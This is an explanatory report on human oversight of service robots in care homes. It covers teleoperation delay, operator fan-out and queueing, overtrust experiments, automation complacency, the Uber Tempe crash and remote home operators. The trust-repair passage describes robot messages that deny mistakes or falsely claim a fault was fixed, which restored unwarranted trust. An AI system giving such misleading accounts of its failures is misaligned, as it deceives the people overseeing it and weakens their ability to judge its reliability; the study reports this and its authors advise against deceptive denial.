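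Delay harms steering more, because the operator keeps correcting errors that are already out of date. Scott MacKenzie and Colin Ware measured the effect of delay in 1993 with a much simpler task, moving a cursor to targets on a screen. When they raised the lag from about 8 milliseconds to 225, movements took 64% longer and the error rate roughly tripled. These figures are not estimates for robots, but they show that a delay well under half a second can make even an easy movement slower and less accurate.

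In experiments that Thomas Sheridan and William Ferrell reported in 1963, people used a remote manipulator with longer delays, of about one to three seconds. The operators learned to make a small movement, wait to see the result and then make another. This kept the manipulator under control but slowed the work. With a one-second delay, a task of ten such movements takes at least ten seconds longer. The extra ten seconds would be acceptable for picking up a dropped spoon but too long for pulling a hot mug away from someone who has started to fall.

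Engineers can avoid much of this by having the operator send goals instead of movements. If the operator tells the robot to put the mug on the nearest table, only one message has to get through, and the robot makes the fine corrections itself. But this works only if the robot is able to do the task, and the most likely reason for an operator to take over is that the robot can't do it.

### When stopping is dangerous

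Stopping a robot in time can still injure someone. Cutting power to a humanoid's legs may make it fall, which can release far more energy than a collision. A 70-kilogram wheeled robot moving at 1.5 metres a second has about 79 joules of kinetic energy. If a humanoid of the same weight topples and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, seven times as much. How badly someone is hurt depends on which part of the robot lands on them, but a bump from a walking humanoid may well do less harm than a fall caused by stopping it.

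Falls can also break the robot. *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (Global Times, 2026) describes footage of a new humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree losing part of a leg after a failed side flip at an event in Hangzhou in October 2026. Nobody had pressed a stop button, and the robot was attempting a move that few care homes would need.

Lifting creates the opposite problem, because stopping may be dangerous. Suppose a robot is moving a resident from bed to a wheelchair when a worker presses the emergency stop. The resident will fall if the arms go slack. If brakes lock the arms instead, the resident will hang in the air, perhaps with a strap pressing on the chest, until somebody lowers them. The safe response is usually to lower the resident slowly, which requires either power or a manual release that the staff know how to use.

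A lost connection makes this worse because the remote operator can no longer control the robot. The robot then has to reach a safe state by itself, and that state depends on the task. The tea robot can brake, but a humanoid might need to kneel, and a lifting robot might need to lower the person it is carrying. If the lifting robot freezes in the middle of a lift, someone in the building has to finish the movement.

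### The robot on the floor in Beijing

News reports from August 2026 seemed to show this kind of failure. The World Robot Conference ran in Beijing from 19 to 23 August, according to People's Daily Online's *From the stage to the shop floor* (2026). NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that fell onto its back during a demonstration and thrashed its arms and legs while engineers struggled to restrain it and turn it off.

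The thrashing is well supported. Video of it circulated on 20 August, and the same day RIA Novosti's *В Пекине гуманоидный робот начал валяться на полу, как "капризный ребенок"* (2026) credited a video report by the Chinese portal Cnwest. The cause is much less certain. NDTV and Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) both say the remote connection "reportedly" failed, and neither names the manufacturer or quotes an investigation. A column in Mint states the lost connection as fact and adds that staff had to pin the robot down to switch it off, but cites no source for either claim. A software fault or a damaged sensor could have caused the same thrashing.

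If the connection did fail, the robot did not go into a safe state when it lost contact with its operator. Whatever the cause, engineers standing beside it apparently could not stop it at once, and a resident at home would probably have done worse. In the Mint column, Mala Bhargava argues that personal robots should have a physical switch that cuts power to movement without relying on Wi-Fi, an app or the robot responding to a command. Such a switch would have been ideal once the robot was on its back, as long as someone could reach the switch without being kicked. If someone had pressed it while the robot was still standing, the robot would probably have fallen over.

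## How many robots can one person oversee?

In simulated search tasks, one person can usefully oversee about eight robots, and operators have managed four robots that talk to the public. The number depends mainly on how long a robot can work without help and how long each request for help takes. Robots start to wait for attention well before the operator runs out of time. These findings apply to helping robots with their tasks. An overseer may be unable to prevent sudden accidents even with only one robot to watch.

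### The fan-out estimate

Fan-out is the number of robots one person can oversee before team performance stops improving. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after someone last attended to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again.

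fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

If the tea robot works for 29 minutes and then needs one minute of help, its fan-out is 30. If someone has to drive it by joystick, its neglect time is close to zero and its fan-out is about one.

Interaction time includes picking a robot, working out what has happened to it, deciding what it should do and giving the command. Olsen and Goodrich think that working out the situation probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. An operator who switches to a new robot sees what is in front of its camera, but has to remember or look for whatever is beside and behind it. This gets harder as the fleet grows, so the formula overestimates fan-out. If each interaction takes two minutes instead of one, the tea robot's fan-out drops from 30 to about 15.

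Slowing a robot down raises its neglect time because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Olsen and Goodrich treat this as a flaw in the measure, since the robot also takes longer to finish its task. In a care-home lounge, slowing the robot may be worth the delay because a slow robot is also easier to stop.

### Where performance stops rising

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* with simulated robots searching a maze. People raced in groups of eight for cash prizes, each with 18 robots, and the researchers measured fan-out, the average number of robots active at once. People kept 1.5 robots going if the robots stopped at every obstacle, 2.9 if they could bounce off obstacles and 5.1 if they could plan a short way ahead. With fewer obstacles, the last figure rose to 9.1. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots cut their fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, so people could not keep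 even one moving all the time. These robots never crashed or fell, so people could trust them more than real ones.

Keeping robots active does not guarantee that more work gets done. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, gave people 4, 8 or 12 robots in a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. When people both steered the robots and searched through their cameras, performance rose between four and eight robots and fell between eight and twelve, while workload rose throughout. The experiment tested only three fleet sizes, so the best number could be anywhere from five to eleven. Velagapudi, Scerri and colleagues (2008), in *Scaling effects in multi-robot control*, report the same pattern, but the two papers share researchers and may share data, so they should not count as independent evidence. The abstract of *Choosing autonomy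 modes for multirobot search* gives a wider range from past work, 3 to 12 robots, depending on the task and how autonomous the robots are.

When robots deal with the public, their operator also has to keep up with conversations, since a visitor who asks a question expects an answer within seconds. In *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots*, Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2009) had one operator control four robots that talked to people and moved around a shopping arcade. The trial shows that one person can handle four such robots, but it doesn't establish an upper limit. Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2011) calculated fan-out for similar robots and proposed customer satisfaction as a performance measure. Customer satisfaction seems right for service robots, because a team can complete every task and still annoy people by making them wait.

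Field practice can be much more cautious. Current deployments in challenging environments still assign an operator or a team of operators to each robot, according to *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (Kenan, García Cárdenas and colleagues, 2026).

### How waiting grows

Suppose 20 tea robots each ask for help twice an hour and each request takes the operator one minute. That makes 40 requests an hour for someone who could handle 60, so the operator is busy two-thirds of the time. In the simplest model of a queue with one server, the average wait before help begins is

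wait = ρ / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of requests a minute, μ is the number the operator can handle a minute, and ρ = λ/μ is the share of time the operator is busy. With 20 robots, the wait is 0.667 / (1 − 0.667), or 2 minutes. With 28 robots, the operator is busy 93% of the time and the average wait is 14 minutes. At 30 robots, which is the fan-out calculated earlier, the queue grows without limit.

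The average also conceals some long waits. With 20 robots, about one request in eight waits more than five minutes.

The model assumes that requests arrive independently and at random, and that the time each one takes varies widely around an average of one minute. It also assumes that the operator handles requests in order, never takes a break and loses no time switching between robots. If every request took exactly a minute, the average waits would halve. The model keeps the rate of requests constant however many robots are already stuck, but in a fixed fleet the rate falls as more robots get stuck, because a robot waiting for help cannot get stuck again. The last column of the table corrects for this by assuming that each robot works for an average of 30 minutes after being helped before it gets stuck again.

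| Robots | Share of time the operator is busy, simple queue | Average wait, simple queue | Average wait, fixed fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 0.5 min | 0.4 min |
| 20 | 67% | 2 min | 1.3 min |
| 25 | 83% | 5 min | 2.1 min |
| 28 | 93% | 14 min | 2.9 min |
| 30 | 100% | No limit | 3.6 min |

The correction makes the wait much shorter when the operator is nearly overloaded. But robots in one building share a Wi-Fi network, a lift and a software version, so they can fail together, which makes the wait longer. If the network drops and all 28 robots each need a minute of help at the same time, the average wait is 13.5 minutes and the last robot waits 27.

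An operator's average workload can be low even if several robots sometimes need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how much help one robot needed while learning four tasks, and calculated that ten such robots would occupy a shared operator 8.5% to 30.8% of the time. The paper warns that these averages don't show the maximum number of simultaneous alerts or the longest wait for help, and nobody tested the calculation by running ten robots together.

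*Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* (2023) describes one person demonstrating the hard parts of tasks to a fleet of robot arms. The fleet is deliberately large enough that another arm is always waiting when the person finishes a demonstration. If each demonstration takes a minute and each arm needs ten minutes to reach the next point where it needs one, the fleet should have at least 11 arms. This suits that work because the person's time is scarce and leaving an arm idle does no harm. In a care home, a robot waiting for its operator may be blocking a corridor or holding a resident's meal, so the home should plan for an operator who is often idle.

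Sharing an operator can also make the robots perform slightly worse. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they worked through cluttered scenes. Twenty scenes took at most 25 minutes of the operator's time instead of 100, but planning took slightly longer and the robots succeeded less often.

### Robots that learn when to ask

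Fewer and better requests for help would shorten the queue. Many robots ask according to a fixed rule, such as sending an alert after standing still for several seconds. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to choose the moment instead. It predicts two quantities on a scale from 0 to 1: how much progress the robot is likely to make alone, and how much it is likely to make after a person helps. It sends alerts most often when the first number is low and the second is high. An alert is unnecessary if the robot will free itself, and wastes the operator's time if no waypoint can free it.

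The two predictions affect the alert indirectly, by helping to train a shared model that separately estimates the long-term value of asking for help and of carrying on. The training data came from 134 simulated tunnel runs, originally collected for the group's experiment on novice and expert operators. The system gained a point for exploring new ground and lost one for failing to. It gained between 6 and 11 points for an alert followed by useful help, and lost a point for an alert if nobody helped and the robot then made progress anyway.

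To test whether intervening worked better than waiting, the researchers replayed 40 random moments from simulated runs twice each, once with an intervention and once with the robot left alone. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with an intervention (95% interval 6.5 to 9.0). They needed both replays because a stuck robot sometimes recovers on its own, so comparing only its progress before and after an intervention would overstate the operator's contribution. However, the simulated operators responded instantly, which a person overseeing 20 robots cannot do.

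Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each person completed three 10-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with fixed-rule alerts and one with learned alerts. The fixed rules triggered an alert when the robot had moved less than four centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Throughout, participants also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected, so they could not simply watch the robot.

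| Measure | No alerts | Fixed-rule alerts | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | None | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to help and then progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time from alert to recovery | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload rating | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot covered 14% more ground with learned alerts than with fixed rules, and people found the work less demanding. Recovery time, trust in the robot and the perceived usefulness of the alerts did not differ significantly.

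This is good evidence that the timing of requests matters, at least for exploring with one robot. With learned alerts, 10.7 alerts at 11 seconds each take up about two minutes of a ten-minute session, so as a rough estimate, one operator could handle about five robots. With fixed rules, the same calculation gives two or three. The study did not test this, and the estimate leaves out the time an operator needs to understand a robot's situation after switching to it. Even with learned alerts, alerts came almost once a minute, far more often than the two an hour in the queue example. Robots in a familiar lounge should get stuck less often than one exploring rough ground, but a care home would need to measure how often before deciding how many operators to hire.

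### Dividing attention across a fleet

When several robots need help at once, a person or a program has to decide which to help first. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) ranks the robots by how much they seem to need a person and assigns the available people to those at the top. The robots learn from this help, so they should need less of it later.

Ranking robots by need works only with a good measure of need. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot with a broken wheel. It would stay at the top of any list based on lack of progress, although the best response might be to abandon it. Jiang and colleagues predict whether help will work, which could address this problem. Their system has handled only one robot at a time, and they leave fleets, where several robots may need the operator at once, to future work.

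*Teamwork in controlling multiple robots* tried a simpler aid, notifying operators when they had spent too long on one robot. It also compared teams that shared 24 robots with teams whose members each took half. In the queue model, a request waits two minutes on average when two operators have 20 robots each, but only about 48 seconds when they share all 40. Either operator might then have to help in a room they have not seen all day, which would offset some of the time saved.

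Other designs give the operator time to catch up. Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots*, used software that staggered four robots' conversations so that they needed the operator at different moments. Sakai, Kawata and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations*, put two robots in each of two booths at an aquarium museum in Osaka. Before the operator joined a conversation to recommend a souvenir, one robot summed up the visitor's tastes aloud to the other so that the operator could hear them. Among 391 visitors, satisfaction was higher when the operator made the recommendation than when the robots did. Both versions included the spoken summary, so the trial did not measure how much it helped. A tea robot could send a similar summary with its request, such as "door to room 12 shut,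 no answer to two knocks".

### Rescuing a robot and preventing harm

Almost all of this research concerns robots that are stuck, slow or in need of an answer. These robots can wait for help, and they can usually detect that they need it. Preventing harm is different because a robot that has not detected a running child will not request help, and even a perfect ranking system will direct the operator to another robot.

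The alert system that Jiang and colleagues built learned from how much ground the robot explored, and its rewards took no account of people nearby. A robot that explored steadily while heading towards a child could therefore have a high autonomy score and be unlikely to send an alert. A care home could train a similar system on near misses, but it would need records of many of them, including ones the robot did not detect at the time.

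Olsen and Goodrich found that users often redirected a robot before it entered a dead end that it had not recognised, but they could do this only while they were looking at that robot. Suppose an operator cycles through the cameras of 20 robots, watching each for three seconds. If a child is visible to one robot for a single second, there is about a one in 15 chance that the operator will see any of it, and even then the operator would have no time to react.

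Having robots report every possible danger doesn't solve this either. If each robot sent an alert whenever someone came close, and people came close 30 times an hour, 20 robots would send 600 alerts an hour. An operator who spent five seconds on each alert would be busy for 50 minutes of every hour, and nearly all the alerts would be about people who were in no danger.

*HELP* (2026) describes a robot-training system that assigns watching and helping to different people, typically two for twelve robots. One stays on the floor to watch and reset the robots, and can force any of them to hand over control. The other takes over remotely through a virtual-reality headset. A predictive model also flags robots that need a takeover, but it does not replace the person on the floor. This arrangement would suit a care home better than a single remote operator, although one person could not watch twelve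 robots if each were in a different room.

Some dangerous situations do leave time for a robot to request help, such as when a lifting robot stops with a resident in the air. That request should interrupt the operator's current task. In the 20-robot example, two-thirds of requests arrive while the operator is busy. If an urgent request only moved to the front of the queue, the resident could stay in the air until the operator had finished helping a robot stuck at a door.

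## When do people trust a robot too much?

People overtrust robots most readily when a robot seems to have an official job, when they have little time or no other information, and when it has worked well for a long time. In experiments, volunteers have followed a robot away from a marked fire exit, and students who thought a robot might be a bomb threat have held the door open for it. For an overseer, the main danger is a robot's long record of working well, because people come to see checking as a waste of time. The opposite error is also common, and people who see a machine make one mistake can stop relying on it even when it does the job better than they do.

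### A guide robot in a staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment. A robot led each of 26 volunteers to a conference room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles, according to Georgia Tech's account of the study, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* While the volunteers sat behind a closed door, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot, now lit up in red, pointing to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving through the signed doorway they had come in by.

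Only 13 of them had seen the robot fail. A result of 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 79%, which would still be surprisingly high for a robot that had just got lost on the way to a meeting room.

The researchers then tested 16 more volunteers to see what would stop people from following the robot. Five saw the robot break down before the alarm and heard from an experimenter that it was broken, but all five still followed it. For another five, the robot stayed where it had broken down and pointed from there, and four went where it pointed. For the last six, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Two tried to go in, two stood waiting beside the robot and two left the way they had come. Robinette told R&D World that only three of all 42 volunteers used the marked exit.

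It is unclear whether the volunteers followed the robot because they trusted it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists the researchers' own reservations. The volunteers may have known they were in no danger, followed the robot to be polite, or thought they had to follow it to finish the experiment. Most were college students, who may trust technology more than other people do. There was also smoke in the hallway they had come through, so they had some reason to try a different exit. The dark room is a better test, but only six people took part in it.

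The objection that people were really trusting the experimenters is somewhat weaker in a care home, because residents and visitors will also assume that whoever put the robot there has made sure it is safe. Several volunteers in the fire study said afterwards that they had followed the robot because of its illuminated sign, which read "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT". The home's logo on a robot's tray may have a similar effect.

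Later work has changed the set-up too much to count as a replication. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated building with animated characters, where the robot's directions went against the movement of the crowd. People followed the robot more often when it gave an explanation.

### Odd requests and a locked door

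Salem, Lakatos and colleagues had people spend time with a home companion robot that either worked properly or behaved erratically (*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, 2015). The robot then made some unusual requests, such as throwing away someone else's letters or pouring orange juice into a plant pot. People who had met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were not noticeably less likely to do what it asked. Their compliance depended more on whether they could undo the action, as they could by taking the letters back out of the bin but not after pouring juice into the soil.

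So a questionnaire can be a poor guide to what people will do. A care worker may tell her manager that she doesn't trust the tea robot and still carry out every instruction on its screen.

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) studied this question outside the laboratory. They placed a small wheeled robot at the locked entrances of two Harvard student residences, where signs warned residents not to let strangers in. A hidden operator made the robot ask passers-by to open the door. In some trials it carried a box of cookies and the branding of an invented delivery company.

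| What the robot asked | People alone who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave the building | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
| To enter | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| To enter, with cookies | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

People on their own were much more likely to let the robot in when it had the disguise, since they otherwise could not tell what it was for. Groups mostly let it in with or without the disguise. Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups may have felt reassured by each other's presence or kept their doubts to themselves. The same could happen in a lounge with four members of staff, if each assumes that another is watching the robot.

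Surprisingly, people opened the door for the robot more often in trials where someone brought up the possibility of a bomb. They did so in 13 of those 15 trials, compared with 29 of the other 57. This difference could be due to chance. The interviews may also have exaggerated it, because researchers asked people who had helped about their "concerns or hesitations" but asked the rest why they had refused. Neither possibility easily explains why people in 13 trials thought of a bomb and still opened the door.

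People who hold a door for a robot may be acting more out of politeness than in response to the robot itself. Booth and colleagues cite a US report from around 2000 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Their own study did not test how many students would have let in a human stranger carrying cookies.

Work on robot height shows even more clearly that compliance is different from trust. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) sent a robotic table to 44 students who had just finished an experiment. A tablet on the table displayed an invitation to answer 300 more questions. Students answered 133 on average when the table was 95 centimetres high and 81 when it was 132 centimetres high, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Many described the shorter table as cute or engaging. Answering a questionnaire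 is harmless, so the students did not overtrust the robot. But its height may have changed how much they were willing to do for it, even though height has no bearing on reliability.

### Taking the robot's word

People can also trust a robot over a person's memory. Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should I Believe?*, showed 176 people online a video in which a family healthcare robot told its user that it was 4 pm and time for their medicine, but the user remembered 5 pm. Asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 viewers chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, and ten chose neither.

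Viewers' choices varied with what they thought had gone wrong. Of the 63 who blamed the user, for instance for misremembering, 55 sided with the robot. So did 16 of the 35 who thought the most likely cause was a problem with the robot, such as a malfunction or wrong information, and 12 of the 35 who thought somebody else had changed its settings.

The viewers had no memory of the 5 pm appointment themselves, because it belonged to a character in a video. The study also did not establish which time was right, so siding with the robot was not necessarily a mistake, since calendars are more reliable than memory for appointment times. The choice is harder to justify for the 28 people who suspected that the robot's information was wrong or altered and acted on it anyway, though some of them may have thought that an hour made little difference. In a real home, the person would have their own memory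 and a pill box to check, and perhaps a daughter to call.

Friendly behaviour can make up for bad performance. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students searched an outdoor area for coded cubes with a robot dog controlled by a hidden researcher. The dog was either good or bad at finding useful cubes. It also either followed the student and did a "happy dance" at each success, or kept its distance. Afterwards, each student solved nine picture puzzles while the dog stood next to the answer it recommended. Its recommendation was wrong for five of the harder puzzles. The researchers had warned all the students that the dog was still learning.

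Students copied the wrong answers of the incompetent but attentive dog about as often as those of the competent dogs, and more often than those of the incompetent, aloof dog, though this last difference was only just significant. In interviews, 68% of the students who discussed trust after working with the incompetent, attentive dog reported high trust in it, compared with 30% for the incompetent, aloof dog. Copying a hint on a hard puzzle is reasonable when you have no idea of the answer, but that was equally true for every group.

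Manor and colleagues see a use for this, and suggest that cheerful gestures could help a warehouse worker keep trusting a robotic arm that makes occasional errors. That seems bad for oversight, because people may check a tea robot less often if it turns to greet staff and nods when they speak, even if it spills just as often.

### How good service reduces checking

None of these experiments lasted long enough for anyone to get used to a robot. Complacency builds up over weeks of ordinary use. A care worker with other things to do sensibly checks on the robot only when it seems worthwhile, and each safe delivery makes checking seem less worthwhile.

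Her experience tells her less than it appears to. Suppose she has seen 200 deliveries without an accident. If the robot fails on a share p of deliveries, independently each time, the chance of such a run is

(1 − p)²⁰⁰

When p is 1.5%, or one delivery in 67, the chance of 200 safe deliveries in a row is still 5%. So at ten deliveries a day, 200 safe ones can't rule out an accident about once a week. If she now looks up for one delivery in 20, nobody will be watching during 19 out of 20 failures, unless something else catches her eye.

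In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh showed that people busy with other tasks noticed fewer of an automated system's failures when it performed consistently. Volunteers steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. For some volunteers, the automation caught the same share of faults throughout, and for others the share alternated between high and low. People with the consistent automation noticed about a third of the faults it missed, while the others noticed about 82%. When watching the gauges was their only job, people did well with either kind of automation.

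Unlike people who lose attention on a long watch, the volunteers were busy and gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention. Care staff nearly always have other tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that practice alone does not eliminate it.

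Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested automation bias in 1999, also with a simulated flight task. Students working without a computer aid noticed 97% of the events that mattered. Students with an aid noticed 59% of the events that it failed to flag. When reliable gauges contradicted the aid's instructions, students followed the instructions about two-thirds of the time. In the lounge, a worker who relies on the robot's alarm could miss the child because the alarm never sounded.

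Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators monitor machines, objected that missing a failure does not prove complacency. Someone with five things to watch will miss some events even if they divide their attention as well as anyone could. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often a person should check and show that they check less often, which few experiments do. A care home whose rota gives staff too much to watch can therefore cause them to miss failures even when they are doing nothing wrong.

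### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her movement with each change, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it identified an emergency but delayed its response for a second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to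 act. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also set Volvo's built-in emergency braking to be disabled whenever Uber's own system was driving.

The operator had spent much of the trip glancing down at a phone streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the impact and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before it. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

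Investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber put two people in each test car until late 2017, when it cut the crew to one. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers seldom checked the footage.

Watching television at the wheel is misconduct, but the automation let the habit develop without being reliable enough to make it safe. In an ordinary car, a driver who looked away for that long would soon have drifted out of the lane. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation.

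The car was travelling at about 39 miles an hour, far faster than any service robot moves near people. But a care home could easily repeat the arrangement by making its robot less ready to stop because a member of staff is present, then giving that person other duties because the robot is so reliable.

### Trusting a machine too little

Some studies find nearly the opposite of the fire experiment. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) had people choose whether to use a robot's guidance in a virtual maze. According to Georgia Tech, people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes.

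In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found the same reaction to statistical forecasts and called it algorithm aversion. People who had watched a forecasting model make errors became less willing to bet on it than on a human forecaster, even when they had seen the model do better. In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported that people initially trusted an automated aid but, after seeing it make errors, distrusted even reliable aids.

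A 2011 meta-analysis by Peter Hancock and colleagues found that trust was more strongly related to a robot's performance than to the characteristics of the person or the setting. That fits the results from the maze and the forecasts, but it seems to conflict with the behavior of the volunteers who followed a broken robot through smoke.

These findings may differ because people had different alternatives. Someone making a forecast can easily ignore the model and use their own judgement, while someone in a smoky corridor has only a few seconds to decide whether to follow a robot that seems to be leading the way out. Errors may lower trust in both cases but change behaviour only where there is an easy alternative. This would also explain why people rated the faulty home robot lower but still followed its instructions, though none of these experiments tests the idea directly.

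An overseer can go from trusting a robot too much to trusting it too little. A worker who has ignored the robot for months may, after one spill, stop it whenever anybody walks past. In the earlier override calculation, she goes from correcting too few errors to interrupting too many good deliveries.

### Which remedies have evidence?

Explaining the robot's behaviour did not stop people from trusting it too much in a study by Wang and colleagues. In half of the study's videos, the robot gave detailed reasons and system records when the user questioned it. Of the viewers who saw this explanation, 59% still chose the robot's time, compared with 69% of those who did not, and the gap could be due to chance. The explanation reduced the share who blamed the user from 50% to 22%, and raised the share who thought someone else had altered the settings from 5% to 35%. Since people who suspected someone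 else were much less likely to obey the robot, the explanation may have had a small effect on obedience that the study was too small to detect.

Explanations can also make overtrust worse. They made people in the simulated evacuation more willing to follow the robot, and Dzindolet and colleagues found that knowing why an aid might err increased people's reliance on it, even when that reliance was unwarranted. Overseers need to know when the robot is likely to be wrong, and a plausible explanation of its reasoning does not give them that information.

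Showing people a machine's uncertainty comes closer to preventing too much trust. In a 2013 simulator study, Tove Helldin and colleagues gave some drivers a continuous display of an automated car's confidence in its own ability. These drivers took over faster when they had to, and trusted the car less. They also spent less time looking at the road, because they could see from the display when they needed to. But a robot that has failed to detect a child may display high confidence until it hits the child.

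Some evidence also supports letting people see automation fail during training. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Students who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than students who had only been told it could fail, though they were still somewhat complacent.

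One lesson would probably fade over months without a failure. The 1993 experiment suggests that people keep checking when they can't predict how well a machine will do. Earlier, we suggested using planned mistakes to measure how many errors staff catch. These could also keep staff checking if they came at irregular intervals. For example, the tea robot might take an empty mug to the wrong armchair. Airports similarly use software to insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The care home would have to tell staff that some mistakes are planned, or they might conclude that the robot is useless.

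Another approach makes people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI. Some had to decide first, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the advice with an explanation did, though people liked them less. The method suits approval before an errand, when a worker could enter which resident is due a hot drink before the robot displays its plan.

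*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) examines trust repair, which deals with the aftermath of an error. In an online hospital game, people chose for each of 60 deliveries whether to send a robot by itself or steer it by hand. After each failure, the robot gave one of four kinds of message. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the choices of 16 people, treating trust as either high or low.

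| Message after a failure | Chance that high trust survived | Chance that low trust became high |
|---|---|---|
| Denying the mistake | 88% | 0% |
| Short explanation | 83% | 0% |
| Long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Apology and promise | 67% | 4% |

With 16 people, the order of the rows may well be wrong. A robot sent by itself succeeded 75% of the time, earning 50 points for a success and losing 100 for a failure, for an average of 12.5 points. Steering by hand always earned 30. The robot would have had to succeed about 87% of the time to be worth sending, so the people with low trust were right, and every message that restored trust lowered players' scores. The long explanations included a claim that someone had fixed the fault or was fixing it, but the success rate stayed at 75% throughout. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denial to deceive people.

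A physical robot produced a similar pattern. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people worked with a four-legged robot on tasks modelled on building-site work. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for another chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust when the robot had been delivering materials and 38% when it had been gathering information. Most of the recovery was in people's ratings of its communication, and their ratings of its competence recovered only partly.

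Trying to repair trust is worthwhile when people have rejected a reliable robot, and the care home can judge reliability only from its own record of failures. After a spill, it helps to tell staff what went wrong, whether anyone has fixed it and how often it has happened since. If nobody has fixed it, staff are right to trust the robot less, and an apology would only undermine that judgment.

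## What can oversight do in homes and care settings?

Human oversight in homes and care settings works best for decisions that leave people time to think, such as which rooms a robot may enter or who should be served hot drinks. It offers little protection against sudden accidents, because the person closest to the robot is often asleep, frail or busy with someone else. A remote operator can provide some of that protection but has to see into the home to do it, so more oversight usually means less privacy.

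### Remote operators in the home

Two American companies offer humanoids that do housework with help from remote operators. 1X is taking orders for NEO, which costs $20,000 or $499 a month. Tau Robotics brings a robot to customers' homes in San Francisco and charges $30 for an hour's cleaning.

According to 1X's product page, *NEO*, the robot works autonomously by default, and the owner can schedule a 1X "Expert" to guide it through chores it doesn't know. The expert can connect only after the owner books a time and then grants access by voice or through an app, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The expert wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about an adult's eye level. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the expert can also hear what goes on, and rings on the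 robot's ears glow blue during the session.

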